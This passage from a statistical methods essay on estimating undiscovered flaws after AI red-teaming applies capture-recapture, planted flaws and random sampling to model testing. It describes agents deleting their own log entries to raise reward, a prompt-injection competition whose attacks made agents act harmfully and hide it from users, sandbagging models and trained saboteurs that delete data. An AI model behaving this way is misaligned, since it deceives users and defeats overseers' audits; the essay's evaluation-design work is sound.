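| Method | The technique, and whether a person or a script applied it | Comparison of methods |
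| Target version | An identifier that the target's server adds | Proof that the target stayed frozen; corrections for patches |
| Full transcript | Every input, tool call and output, including failures | Matching under another rule; checks for unreported successes |
| Outcome | The team's verdict, the judge's verdict and any technical error | Separating failed attacks from broken tests |
| Compute | Tokens, cost and number of responses sampled | Effort of automated searches |
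| Active hours | Time spent searching, without breaks or paperwork | Discovery curves; catch–effort models |
| Source of the idea | Own work, a publication, an earlier success or a rumour | Corrections for leaks and known flaws |

Software on the target's server can fill in most of these fields, and should do so even if the teams keep their own logs. Theodoro points out that a missing log entry usually leaves no visible gap. The organiser controls the target and can number every request as it arrives, which makes missing entries easy to spot.

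The numbering works only if every request goes through the server. In one of Theodoro's simulations, 5% of an agent's actions bypassed the counter that numbered them, and the 95% interval based on the counter contained the true total in only 0.2% of cases. The frozen copy should therefore be reachable only through the server.

If a red team's script sends 500 variants of a prompt, the log should have 500 entries. Theodoro gave an agent a tool that could run many operations in one call, and the agent took about 86% of its 1,283 actions that way. The logs recorded each call as one entry, and the 95% interval for the number of actions then contained the true count only 76% of the time.

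Each attempt also needs an identifier so that the organiser can link the team's notes to the server's record. If an AI agent does the searching, software outside its control should assign the identifiers and keep the log. Theodoro cites experiments in which agents deleted entries from their own logs when asked to, and sometimes unasked when doing so raised their reward.

### What the log can reveal

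A logged attempt can fail because the test or a tool was faulty, not because the target resisted. Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from a customer-service test for AI agents and found that 25 of its 50 tasks had errors or ambiguities, such as a wrong entry in the database. When they excluded those tasks, the share of tasks that an agent completed on all five tries rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 agents. Similarly, a red team whose attempts failed because of a broken tool hasn't searched the part of the target it was attacking, however many hours it logged.

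Logs can also settle disagreements between teams. In the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), three government institutes gave the same model the same maths test, and their results differed by more than five percentage points. The institutes compared code and transcripts and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software extracted answers. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. Without the transcripts, the institutes could have attributed the gap to the model.

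Discovery times can point to a leak. If two teams follow similar timetables and find flaws independently, each should be first to find about half of the flaws they share. The chance that team B is second on at least 11 of 12 shared flaws is then about 0.3%. A leak would explain such a result, but so would team A searching chat in the first week and team B in the second, so the organiser has to compare times within each stratum.

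A success with no failed attempts before it is also worth checking. The team may have heard about the flaw or practised on another model, so the log should include practice runs.

The organiser can search the transcripts for successes that a team didn't report, perhaps because it considered them too obvious, and add them to its list. Sometimes a team triggers a flaw without noticing, so the organiser has to decide beforehand whether such accidents count and apply the same rule to every team. Counting them makes the result depend less on what each team thought worth reporting, but someone has to judge every transcript.

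If the developer later diagnoses the causes of the attacks, the matchers can use the transcripts to sort the findings by cause and report a second estimate alongside the one they promised.

### Which differences in effort matter

It is natural to worry that one team worked longer than the other, but unequal total effort does not by itself bias a two-team estimate. If a team has the same chance of finding a flaw in every hour of searching, its detection probability after t hours is:

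p = 1 − e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate at which a team finds a particular flaw. Suppose team B's detection probability is 30%. Doubling its hours raises this to 51%, so it finds 51 of the 100 flaws and shares about 20.4 of them with team A, which finds 40. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 40 × 51 / 20.4 = 100, as before. The extra hours also make the estimate more precise.

If both teams spend most of their time on the same strata, such as chat, the pooled estimate is too low, just as it was for two teams that were both better at chat. Hours per stratum are much easier to record than skill, so the organiser can detect this imbalance and estimate the strata separately.

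The number of prompts is a poor measure of effort. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's early models, mostly from crowdworkers who earned a fixed amount for every five conversations. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term for some group starting with a given letter. They could produce dozens of attacks this way with almost no searching.

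*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) instead reports the number of distinct, validated vulnerabilities found per unit of time. Time is a better measure of effort for people than for AI agents, because an operator can run a hundred agents at once, so compute is the better measure for agents. There is no obvious way to convert an expert's hour into dollars of computing, but the organiser rarely needs to, because the bias depends on how each team divided its own effort between strata. If one team spent 70% of its hours on chat and the other spent 75% of its compute there, they concentrated on the same area.

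The log also has to record how many responses a team sampled for each prompt. Ganguli and colleagues showed their testers two responses at every turn, which gave them twice as many chances to catch a harmful one. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish success on a single try from the best result over many tries. A log that mixes the two can make one team look more skilled when it only sampled more.

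### Discovery curves and catch–effort models

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct flaws a team has found against its cumulative effort. It usually rises steeply at first and flattens as new flaws become harder to find. Ecologists use the same pattern to estimate the size of an animal population from a single series of catches. *Effectiveness of removals of the invasive lionfish* uses one such catch–effort model, the Leslie model, for divers who repeatedly remove lionfish from a reef. The catch per unit of effort is proportional to the number of fish left:

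Catch per unit of effort = q · (N − K)

N is the starting population, K is the number already removed, and q is the fraction of the remaining fish that one unit of effort removes. Plotting catch per unit of effort against K gives a straight line that reaches zero when K equals N. In a red-team exercise, the organiser counts each flaw only the first time the team finds it, so the team doesn't have to remove anything.

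Suppose team A searches for four ten-hour blocks and finds 12, 11, 9 and 8 new flaws, 40 in all. Before each block it had found 0, 12, 23 and 32. If we plot the new flaws in each block against the number found before it, the best-fitting line reaches zero new flaws at about 93, which is an estimate of the total. This estimate uses only team A's results and is close to the 97 estimated from the overlap with team B.

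That agreement is fragile. If team A had found one of its first-block flaws in the last block instead, the counts would be 11, 11, 9 and 9, and the estimate would rise to 145. The search covers only the first part of the curve, so a small change in slope changes the estimate a lot.

The model also assumes that each hour of testing uncovers the same fraction of the remaining flaws. *Removal modelling in ecology*, a review, notes how strongly the approach relies on extra effort catching a higher proportion of the population. The estimate falls when a team tires and finds less per hour, and rises when it learns and finds more, even if the number of flaws is the same. A single reusable template can add 25 findings in an afternoon, after which the curve reflects when the team had its idea more than how many flaws are left.

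The Leslie model also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. *Capture history analysis for spatial wildlife surveys with detection times* (2026) calls a constant chance of capture unrealistic for trapping, because animals that live far from the traps are harder to catch. Flaws also vary in how hard they are to find. For the earlier target of 50 easy and 50 hard flaws (detection probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 over the whole search), the Leslie model estimates about 64 flaws, close to the 66 estimated from the overlap between two such teams. Both estimates are about a third too low because both methods treat all flaws as equally easy to find, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

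Effort data are of little use for estimating the total number of flaws unless the rate of new findings declines. *Accounting for variable detection functions in temporal abundance modeling via transfer learning* (2026) points out that catch per unit of effort (here, flaws found per hour) carries no information about detection probability. A team that steadily finds one flaw an hour could be finding 1% of 100 flaws each hour or 0.1% of 1,000.

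Logged effort can still help when combined with other data. *Bayesian decision theory for wildlife management under uncertainty* (2026) describes a model of muskrat trapping in which the chance of capture depends on the recorded trapping hours. An organiser could likewise let each team's detection probability depend on its hours in each stratum. For most exercises, though, the discovery curve is more useful as a warning. If the overlap suggests that few flaws remain but both teams were still finding new ones as fast as on the first day, the estimate is probably wrong.

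### What counts as one trial

A skilled tester chooses each prompt in light of the previous reply, so the results depend on one another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that such an adaptive campaign counts as one trial, even if its log contains 10,000 prompts. Repeating the trial requires starting again from the beginning with a different operator or random seed and no shared state.

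The distinction between prompts and campaigns matters most when a team finds nothing. Kaur calculates that if 520 independent prompts produce no harmful reply, the rate of harmful replies to such prompts is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. If all 520 prompts belong to one campaign, they count as a single trial, and the same calculation shows only that such a campaign's chance of success is below 95%. Five separate failed campaigns would lower that limit to 45%.

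Several prompts made from the same template count as more than one independent attempt, but fewer than their full number. If each template produces 25 prompts whose results have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction for clustering treats 520 prompts as equivalent to about 153 independent ones.

An organiser of an overlap exercise can't split one team's two-week log in half and treat the halves as two teams, because in the second week the team either builds on what it found in the first or deliberately avoids it. Two runs of the same AI agent with different seeds count as separate trials by Kaur's definition, but they still tend to miss the same flaws.

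Kaur wants every red-team report to give the unit of trial, the exact number of trials and successes, and the number of responses per prompt. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading AI models, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. A good log makes these numbers easy to report.

### Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the competition that NIST summarised. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots in 8. The attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a file. In most scenarios, an attack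 had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action, and an AI judge scored the reply.

The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, which helped prevent everyone from attacking the same famous model. Participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. After exact duplicates were removed, the log contained 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are shares of all attempts, so the three-quarters that were never submitted count as failures, even if some of them worked.

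The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of attempts, submissions and successes. Ganguli and colleagues had similarly found that about 50 of some 300 workers produced around 80% of the attacks. A large number of participants therefore doesn't guarantee a large number of serious searches.

Participants could also carry a successful strategy from one model to another. In the most widely used template, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation and showed it a fake control panel. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks of this kind, all from one person, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other four groups of near-identical attacks also came from one person each.

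For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues infer that even the more robust models remain vulnerable under sustained attack, which seems right. But the organisers removed only exact copies, so a reworded version of an old attack still counted as a new success. The rise is therefore not evidence that participants kept finding new flaws at a steady rate.

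A target with only 20 flaws could produce the same straight line. Suppose 3% of attempts succeed and each success exposes one of the 20 flaws at random. There would be about 300 successes after 10,000 attempts and about 600 after 20,000, but the first 100 successes would already have exposed nearly all the flaws. For most of the competition, the number of successes would keep rising while the number of distinct flaws found barely changed.

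Even changes in the curves' slopes need explaining. Some steeper stretches coincided with the discovery of a reusable template, and one model's curve went flat for a while because technical problems limited access to the model. Someone who didn't know about these problems might have concluded that attackers were running out of ideas.

The organisers plot who made each attempt and in what order, so they evidently recorded both. A researcher with the full data could therefore draw proper discovery curves and measure the overlap between pairs of active participants. Gray Swan shared the full data only with the British and American government institutes. Each AI developer received the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and the public can download 95 attacks on one open model.

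### What logging costs

Storing text is cheap. At 20 kilobytes per conversation, all of the competition's attempts would fit in about 5 gigabytes, although screenshots take up far more.

Logging takes staff time, so testers should have to enter only what software can't know, mainly the method and the source of the idea, and only once per line of attack rather than for every prompt. Ganguli and colleagues asked testers to describe their plan briefly before each conversation. This is a good model because testers can't revise the plan after seeing the result.

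Reading the transcripts takes longer still. An organiser might have people read every reported success and a random sample of 200 failures. At five minutes each, the failures alone would take about 17 hours. AI models can screen the rest. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing such a model's labels with human labels on transcripts that nobody used to tune the model's instructions. For long agent runs, *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that shows each classification next to the agent's recorded reasoning and actions, so reviewers can check it without reading the whole transcript.

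The most serious drawback of a complete log is that it contains working attacks and harmful answers. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that someone could use their published data to train a more harmful model. They also found 916 attacks that sought personal information, and filtered out possible addresses and identity numbers because they couldn't always tell whether the model had invented them. Reviewers could preview the harmful text and skip a conversation. Organizers of an overlap exercise should at least encrypt the log, limit access to named people, give matchers a redacted copy and set a date for deleting the rest.

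Testers may also behave differently when someone records everything they do. They may avoid half-formed ideas that could look foolish, send easy prompts to appear busy, or rehearse on another model that isn't being logged. A company that sells its attack methods may hold back its best ones. The organiser can reduce these effects by promising not to use the logs to rate or pay individual testers, and by keeping the logs sealed until the blind stage ends. Sealing the logs also protects the blinding, because a team that saw its rivals' failed attempts would know where not to look.

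## Checking the teams with planted flaws and random samples

A log records where a team searched, but not how much it missed there. An overlap estimate relies on assumptions about what teams miss, such as that at least one team is equally likely to find every flaw. An organiser can replace some of these assumptions with measurements by planting flaws and counting how many the team finds, or by testing a random sample of cases alongside the team.

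### Estimating from planted flaws

Programmers call the planting of defects error seeding, and it goes back to Harlan Mills's 1972 proposal. A guide to software testing from NBS, the US National Bureau of Standards, gives the formula. If testers find K of S planted errors and also find I real ones, the estimated number of real errors is:

E = I · S / K

Suppose a red team finds 12 of 20 planted flaws (60%) and 30 natural ones. If it found the same share of the natural flaws, the target has 30 × 20 / 12 = 50 natural flaws, 20 of them still unfound. The method works with a single team, so it doesn't require matching reports between teams.

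Twenty planted flaws don't measure the detection rate very precisely. A team that finds 12 of 20 could have a true rate from about 36% to 81% (a 95% interval), which puts the total between about 37 and 83. If the team found 48 of 80 planted flaws, the range for the total would narrow to about 42 to 62, but this would require making 80 realistic flaws.

NBS also gives a formula for teams that find every planted flaw. Suppose a team looks for one severe kind of flaw and finds all 19 planted examples but no natural ones. If there were a single natural flaw, as easy to find as the others, the 20 flaws would turn up in random order, and the natural one would come last only 1 time in 20. The organiser can therefore be 95% confident that there is none. More generally, the confidence that a target has at most E natural flaws, when the team has found all S planted ones and no more than E natural ones,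 is:

Confidence = S / (S + E + 1)

The confidence falls quickly as fewer flaws are planted. With 9 planted flaws, the confidence that there are at most 10 natural flaws is only 45%.

### Whether planted flaws are as easy to find as natural ones

Planted flaws give an accurate estimate of the number of natural flaws only if the two kinds are equally easy to find on average. If the team finds 60% of the planted flaws but only 30% of the natural ones, its 30 natural findings lead to an estimate of 50 natural flaws when the target has 100. Individual flaws can differ by any amount in how easy they are to find, so this condition is less strict than the one for overlap between teams, where such variation alone biases the estimate.

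Knight and Ammann (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, tested planting errors in ordinary software. According to a later summary, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, they took 17 programs written separately for the same task and made 408 versions, each with one planted error. They measured how long each version ran, on average, before it failed. Both the planted errors and the programs' original errors ranged from easy to very hard to find, so the two kinds seemed roughly comparable. Occasionally a planted error corrected an original one.

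Evidence from language models is less encouraging. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. They planted each behaviour by training some models on example conversations and others on invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

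An AI agent investigated each model with various tools and could name up to ten suspected behaviours. The same 14 behaviours were planted with each combination of training methods, but the agent identified the planted behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest combination and 22.2% on the hardest, averaged over the tools. If these were a red team's detection rates for planted flaws, a team that found 30 natural flaws would estimate a total of about 58 at the first rate and 135 at the second. An organiser who plants flaws by only one method cannot tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

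The way flaws are planted can also favour one team's tools. AuditBench's most successful tool made the model continue raw text, and raised the agent's overall success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents. If all the planted flaws came from training on documents, a team that used this tool would look better than it is.

An average can hide differences of this kind. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and the deference to users in 17. When it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated program that probes models in simulated conversations, the numbers were 37 and 41. The success rates over both behaviours were almost identical, at 60% and 61%, although the agent with transcripts found the first behaviour less often and the second more often. The organiser should therefore plant flaws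 of several kinds in every stratum and report the detection rates separately.

Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow training of this sort may leave traces that make the models easier to audit than models whose problems arose more diffusely. They also left the original model's quirks in place, so an agent might get no credit for reporting a real problem that nobody had planted.

The organiser can make planted flaws more realistic by reusing flaws that earlier versions of the system had, provided the teams haven't read about them. The organiser should still use the results of the exercise to compare planted and natural flaws.

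In the running example, team A found 12 of the 30 natural flaws on team B's list, or 40%. If it also found 12 of 20 planted flaws, or 60%, the planted ones were probably too easy, especially since team B's list is likely to contain the easier natural flaws. With lists this short, the gap could be due to chance, but it changes the estimated total number of natural flaws. Dividing team A's 40 natural findings by 60% gives 67, compared with 97 from the overlap.

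An organiser can also use the order of discovery to check whether the planted flaws were as hard to find as the natural ones. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, defines the share of planted faults found as a function of time, which the organiser can calculate from the log. If a team found 10 of its 12 planted flaws in the first quarter of its search but only 8 of its 30 natural ones, the planted flaws were easier to find.

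Planted flaws can also show whether two teams tend to miss the same things. Suppose team A finds 12 of the 20 planted flaws, team B finds 10, and they share 9. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 9, or about 13, but the organiser knows there are 20. An overlap estimate for the natural flaws is probably too low as well. The organiser can report the discrepancy beside that estimate, but shouldn't scale the estimate up by half, because the error for natural flaws may be a different size.

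### Planting in the target or in a separate model

The organiser can plant flaws in the copy of the target that the teams attack, or in a separate calibration model used only to measure the teams' detection rates. Planting in the target measures the search that the organiser cares about, because the teams meet the planted flaws under the same conditions as the natural ones and don't know which are which.

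A planted flaw could reach real users if somebody forgets to remove it. Planting flaws only in the frozen copy, and deleting that copy afterwards, avoids this. Planted flaws can also interfere with natural ones, as Knight and Ammann's experiment showed. After the blind stage, someone should replay all the natural findings on a clean copy and discard any that don't work there. This removes flaws that the planting created by accident, but it can't recover natural flaws that the planting hid.

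The side effects of a planted flaw are easier to control when the flaw is in the software around a model. An engineer can make a filter skip one encoding, or give a tool one permission it shouldn't have, and check that little else has changed. Planting a tendency in the model itself requires further training, which may alter its behaviour in unrelated areas, so it is better to use a separate model for this.

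Searching a calibration model with planted flaws takes up some of a team's time, and the team's detection rate on that model applies to the target only if it searches both in the same way. The team should have the same access to both models, spend equal time on each, and not know which is the calibration model. A team that recognises the calibration model may search it harder and so appear better than it is. An organiser can reuse the calibration model with later teams only while its planted flaws remain secret.

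### Why clean controls are needed

A team that reported a problem in every model it saw would find every planted flaw. The organiser needs clean controls to detect this, which are models that lack the planted flaw but otherwise look the same to the team. For ordinary attacks, replaying each finding removes most false reports. Controls matter more when a team must judge whether a model has a hidden tendency, such as secretly underperforming in tests, because a single replay can't confirm it either way.

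In the final round of the sandbagging game that Taylor and colleagues ran, for example, two of five models hid some of their abilities. After 160 person-hours, the searching team had caught one of the two, a detection rate of 50%, but it had also accused all three benign models. This was partly because their makers had trained odd habits into them, such as overusing double negatives. An accusation from this team was therefore no evidence that a model was hiding anything. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly.

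Taylor and colleagues conclude that they can't estimate detection rates from their game. They had only ten models, counting those in the trial round, and one searching team, which could not repeat the game once it knew the answers.

They also doubt that their planted models behave like real ones. They trained the models directly to underperform unless a password appeared, so the models had no need to reason about when to hide an ability. A real model might write such reasoning down, which would make it easier to catch. But a real model might also resist attempts to bring out its abilities. The planted models returned to full performance after a single correct demonstration of a task. Detection rates from the game could therefore be too high or too low, and there is no way to tell which from the game itself.

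Kaur explains why both kinds of reference model, unsafe and acceptable, matter when a red team finds nothing. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Failure is then nine times as likely against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one, so a failed campaign lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 9. If the campaign still succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but also against 85% of acceptable ones, one failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Even five separate failures lower them by a factor of about 7.6, less than a single failure by the more discriminating team.

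Kaur argues that nobody can judge how much a clean result means without what Kaur calls a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. Applying the success rate on a positive control to the real target assumes that the target won't notice it is being tested and behave better than the control did. The success rate on acceptable models is even harder to measure, because someone first has to know which models are acceptable. If only an upper limit on that rate is available, using it gives a cautious answer.

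### Anthropic's saboteur audit

In January 2026, Anthropic tested its pre-release alignment audit using planted saboteurs and clean controls. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the researchers trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The researchers instructed a model to commit sabotage and recorded what it did. They then removed the instruction and the model's private reasoning from the records and trained the saboteurs on the rest. They also trained one saboteur on invented documents describing how Claude had turned against the company.

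Two benign models served as controls. All five models had the same knowledge of Anthropic's internal work, so the auditor could not identify the saboteurs by what they knew about it. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. On its own, the automated agent identified only the most blatant saboteur. It had obtained clear evidence against the other two, including explicit statements that they meant to commit sabotage, and the scores for individual transcripts almost always reflected this. But the evidence was not apparent in the agent's overall report or average scores, which covered many transcripts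 of other odd behaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

So the agent's search had worked, but its summary had failed. An organiser can look for similar problems by tracing each missed planted flaw through the log. The team may never have tried that part of the target, may have triggered the flaw without noticing, or may have noticed it and left it out of the report. More search time would help only in the first case.

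Both controls misbehaved more than the production version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though nobody had trained them to commit sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues note that if the controls had behaved as well as the production version, the average scores would have exposed every saboteur, and the automated audit would have seemed good enough by itself. A control should therefore go through training as similar as possible to that of the planted models, without the planted flaw.

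Catching three saboteurs out of three is encouraging, but an audit that catches 37% of saboteurs would do so about 5% of the time. These saboteurs were also relatively easy to detect. They had no training in hiding from an audit, and they sometimes sabotaged coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to catch them. The result is little evidence of how well the audit would detect a model that makes its sabotage look like honest mistakes.

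### Using a random sample as one of the searches

Planted flaws measure how well a team searches, but the estimate depends on how realistic the flaws are. If the organiser can list everything there is to test, a random sample from that list avoids this problem. Epidemiologists call such a sample an anchor stream.

*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (Lyles, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a retirement community that offers its residents voluntary tests for a disease. People with symptoms are more likely to get tested, so the share of positive tests is a poor guide to how common the disease is in the whole community. After the voluntary testing closes, the staff draw a random sample from the full list of residents and test those people too. The random draw makes the sample independent of the voluntary tests, whatever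 led people to volunteer.

A red team resembles the voluntary tests because it searches where it expects to find flaws. To add an anchor stream, the organiser divides the search space into test cells, such as one technique applied to one harm in one language. With 20 techniques, 25 harms and 10 languages, there are 5,000 cells. Testers try a random sample of these cells after the red team has finished.

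Let n11 be the number of failing cells that both the red team and the sample found, n10 the number that only the red team found, and n01 the number that only the sample found. Let ψ (the Greek letter psi) be the share of all cells in the sample. The red team's failing cells, n11 + n10, need no estimating. If the team missed U failing cells, each of them had a chance ψ of being in the sample, so n01 is about ψ · U, and U is about n01 / ψ. The estimated total is therefore:

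N = n11 + n10 + n01 / ψ

Suppose the red team finds 60 failing cells, and a 10% sample of 500 cells finds 9 that the team missed. The estimated total is 60 + 9 / 0.1 = 150 failing cells. The team missed about 90 of these. The sample found 9 of them, so about 81 remain unknown.

*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the variance as n01(1 − ψ) / ψ². In the example, this is 9 × 0.9 / 0.01 = 810, so the standard error is about 28 and a rough 95% interval runs from 93 to 207.

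The same data allow two other estimates. The table assumes that the sample contains 6 of the team's 60 failing cells, the number expected on average.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample alone (15 failures in 500 cells) | 150 | 36 |
| Chapman's formula (60, 15 and 6 shared) | 138 | 35 |
| Anchor stream | 150 | 28 |

Chapman's formula is less precise because it uses the overlap to estimate the chance that a failing cell is in the sample, even though the organiser already knows this chance is 10%. If only 3 of the team's cells had been in the sample, Chapman's estimate would rise to 197, while the anchor-stream estimate would still be 150.

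Lyles and colleagues tested the anchor-stream method in simulations where 90% of people with symptoms volunteered for testing and 20% of the others did. With 500 people, 50 of them infected, and a 10% sample, its estimates averaged 50.0 and had a standard deviation of 13.9. Estimates from the sample alone were also right on average, but their standard deviation was 20.0.

For an exercise with several teams, the method's most useful property may be that the teams don't have to be independent. Ge and colleagues show that an analyst can merge any number of non-random sources into one list before applying the formula, however strongly the sources depend on one another. Two red teams could therefore pool their findings even if they had read the same papers or seen each other's results. Suppose the running example's 58 flaws were failing cells on such a list, and a 10% sample found 4 more. The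 estimate would be 58 + 40 = 98, with a standard error of 19. This is close to the overlap estimate of 97 and slightly less precise, but it doesn't require the teams to be independent.

### What the sample requires

The list of cells has to be complete, because the estimate covers only the cells on it. The list will omit techniques that nobody has thought of and any languages the organiser left out. The red team can reveal some of these gaps if it is free to search beyond the list. If 15 of its 75 reported failures fit no cell, the organiser should count those 15 separately and warn readers that the list is missing a good deal. Several failing cells may also share one flaw, since a single weakness might appear in all ten languages. The matching rule therefore has to treat the cell as the unit, or the 150 will overstate the number of flaws.

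A computer should draw the cells at random, regardless of what the team found, after the blind stage has ended. If the team learned beforehand which cells were in the sample, it might concentrate on them. Fewer undiscovered failures would then remain in those cells, and the estimate would be too low. Testers also have to try every cell drawn, including the tedious ones. If they skip cells that look safe or require a tool that is broken, the sample is no longer random.

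*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to a first search that records only positive results, so people who tested negative can't be distinguished from people who were never tested. Most red teams' reports have the same gap because they list only successful attacks. The random sample, however, must record both failures and passes.

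The hardest requirement for a red team to meet is a test that reliably detects whether a cell fails. A blood test works much the same for everyone, but a skilled attacker may succeed in a cell where a standard script finds nothing. If the sample's testers recognise only 60% of the failing cells, they find 5.4 new ones on average instead of 9, and the estimate drops from 150 to 114. The organiser can measure this recognition rate by secretly planting failures in the sample. If testers catch 60% of them, dividing by 0.6 as well as by ψ gives 60 + 5.4 / (0.1 × 0.6) = 150 again. The correction works only if the planted failures are as hard to recognise as the ones the team missed.

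False alarms on the red team's list are easier to correct for. Ge and colleagues use the sample to estimate the share of reported cases that a careful check would confirm, then multiply the number of reported cases by that share. This would suit an automated red team that flags more cells than people can check. Suppose it flags 600 cells, a 10% sample includes 60 of them, and reviewers confirm 45. Then about 450 of the 600 are real failures. If the sample also contains 9 failures that the red team missed, it missed about 90 overall, and the estimated total is 450 + 90 = 540.

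The sample has to be large to give a precise answer. If U is the number of failing cells that the team missed, the sampling share needed for a given standard error SE is:

ψ = U / (SE² + U)

With 90 missed failures, reducing the standard error to 15 requires sampling 90 / (225 + 90), or about 29%, of the cells, which is 1,429 cells instead of 500. Sampling more heavily where failures seem likely can reduce the standard error without adding tests. Suppose the organiser samples 30% of the 1,000 cells that seem riskiest and 5% of the other 4,000, which is still 500 tests, and adds the estimates for the two groups. If 70 of the 90 missed failures are in the risky group, the standard error falls from 28 to about 23. If the organiser has misjudged the risk and only 20 are there, it rises to about 37, although the estimate is still right on average.

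When failures are rare, even a fairly large sample may find none. Suppose the red team found 6 failing cells out of 5,000 and missed 4. A 10% sample has a 66% chance of containing none of those 4, in which case the estimate is 6 and the variance formula gives zero, as if the estimate were certain. If the sample contains one, the estimate jumps to 16, so it can never equal the true total of 10. When a sample finds nothing new, the organiser should therefore report an upper limit on the number of missed failures. If the team had missed 28 failing cells, a 10% sample would contain none of them about 5% of the time, so the organiser can be 95% confident that the team missed no more than 28.

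## How many teams to use and what each precaution costs

Random samples, planted flaws, blinding, matching and logging all take staff time. On a fixed budget, this leaves fewer hours for searching, so more flaws go undiscovered. These precautions are worthwhile only if different plausible values of the estimate would lead the developer to act differently.

Suppose the developer will release the model if fewer than 20 flaws remain and will otherwise extend the search. In the running example, the rough 95% interval puts the total between 64 and 130, so between 6 and 72 flaws remain. The developer can't decide from this estimate, because the range extends both below and above 20. The same interval would have been good enough to tell whether more than 100 flaws remain. The organiser should therefore agree on the threshold with the developer first, and then work out whether an affordable exercise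 could answer the question.

### How precise two teams can be

For two independent teams, the standard error of the estimated total, as a fraction of that total, is roughly:

Relative error ≈ √[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (N · p₁ · p₂)]

The denominator is the expected number of shared flaws, so an exercise with few matches gives a poor estimate. The table applies the formula to a target with 100 flaws. The last column shows the range within two standard errors of the true number of unfound flaws.

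| Each team finds | Shared flaws | Relative error of the total | Flaws unfound | Range for flaws unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 40% | 64 | 0 to 144 |
| 40% | 16 | 15% | 36 | 6 to 66 |
| 60% | 36 | 7% | 16 | 3 to 29 |

The developer cares about the 16 flaws that remain unfound. A 7% error on the total of 100 is an error of 7 flaws, which is large compared with 16. Better teams reduce the error, but they also leave fewer flaws unfound. With 100 flaws and two teams, the standard error is at least 40% of the number unfound, however good the teams are.

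Each team would have to find about 68% of all the flaws to show that fewer than 20 remain. About 10 would then be left, and the upper end of the range would be about 19. If each hour of searching finds a constant fraction of the remaining flaws, a team needs about 2.25 times as long to find 68% as to find 40%.

The organiser has to guess the number of flaws and the detection probabilities beforehand, perhaps from a trial run, and should try several values. Averages from other projects can mislead. In the crowdtesting projects that Wang and colleagues studied, the crowd needed between 27 and 435 reports to reach 90% of the bugs it eventually found.

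### When a rough estimate still helps

An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) gives the example of a company that wants its software inspections to find at least 57% of defects. An inspection finds 20 of 30 defects, but the total is estimated at 24, so the inspection appears to have found 83% of the defects instead of 67%. Both figures are above 57%, so the company is right to accept the inspection.

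One study simulated two-person inspections of documents with 30 defects, using 48 combinations of inspector skill and defect difficulty. For each combination, it measured how often the estimated number of defects led to the right choice between accepting a document and inspecting it again. It compared that rate with the rate from always accepting the document, which it describes as the usual practice. Of six estimation methods, the study recommends Chapman's formula, partly because it always produces an estimate.

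When each inspector found 45% of the defects on average, always accepting was right 91% of the time and deciding by Chapman's estimate was right 82% of the time. When each found 30%, always inspecting again was right 81% of the time, deciding by the estimate 43%, and always accepting 19%. The estimate is useful mainly to someone who doesn't know which of the two situations applies. If both are equally likely, deciding by the estimate is right 63% of the time, always accepting 55%, and always inspecting again 45%.

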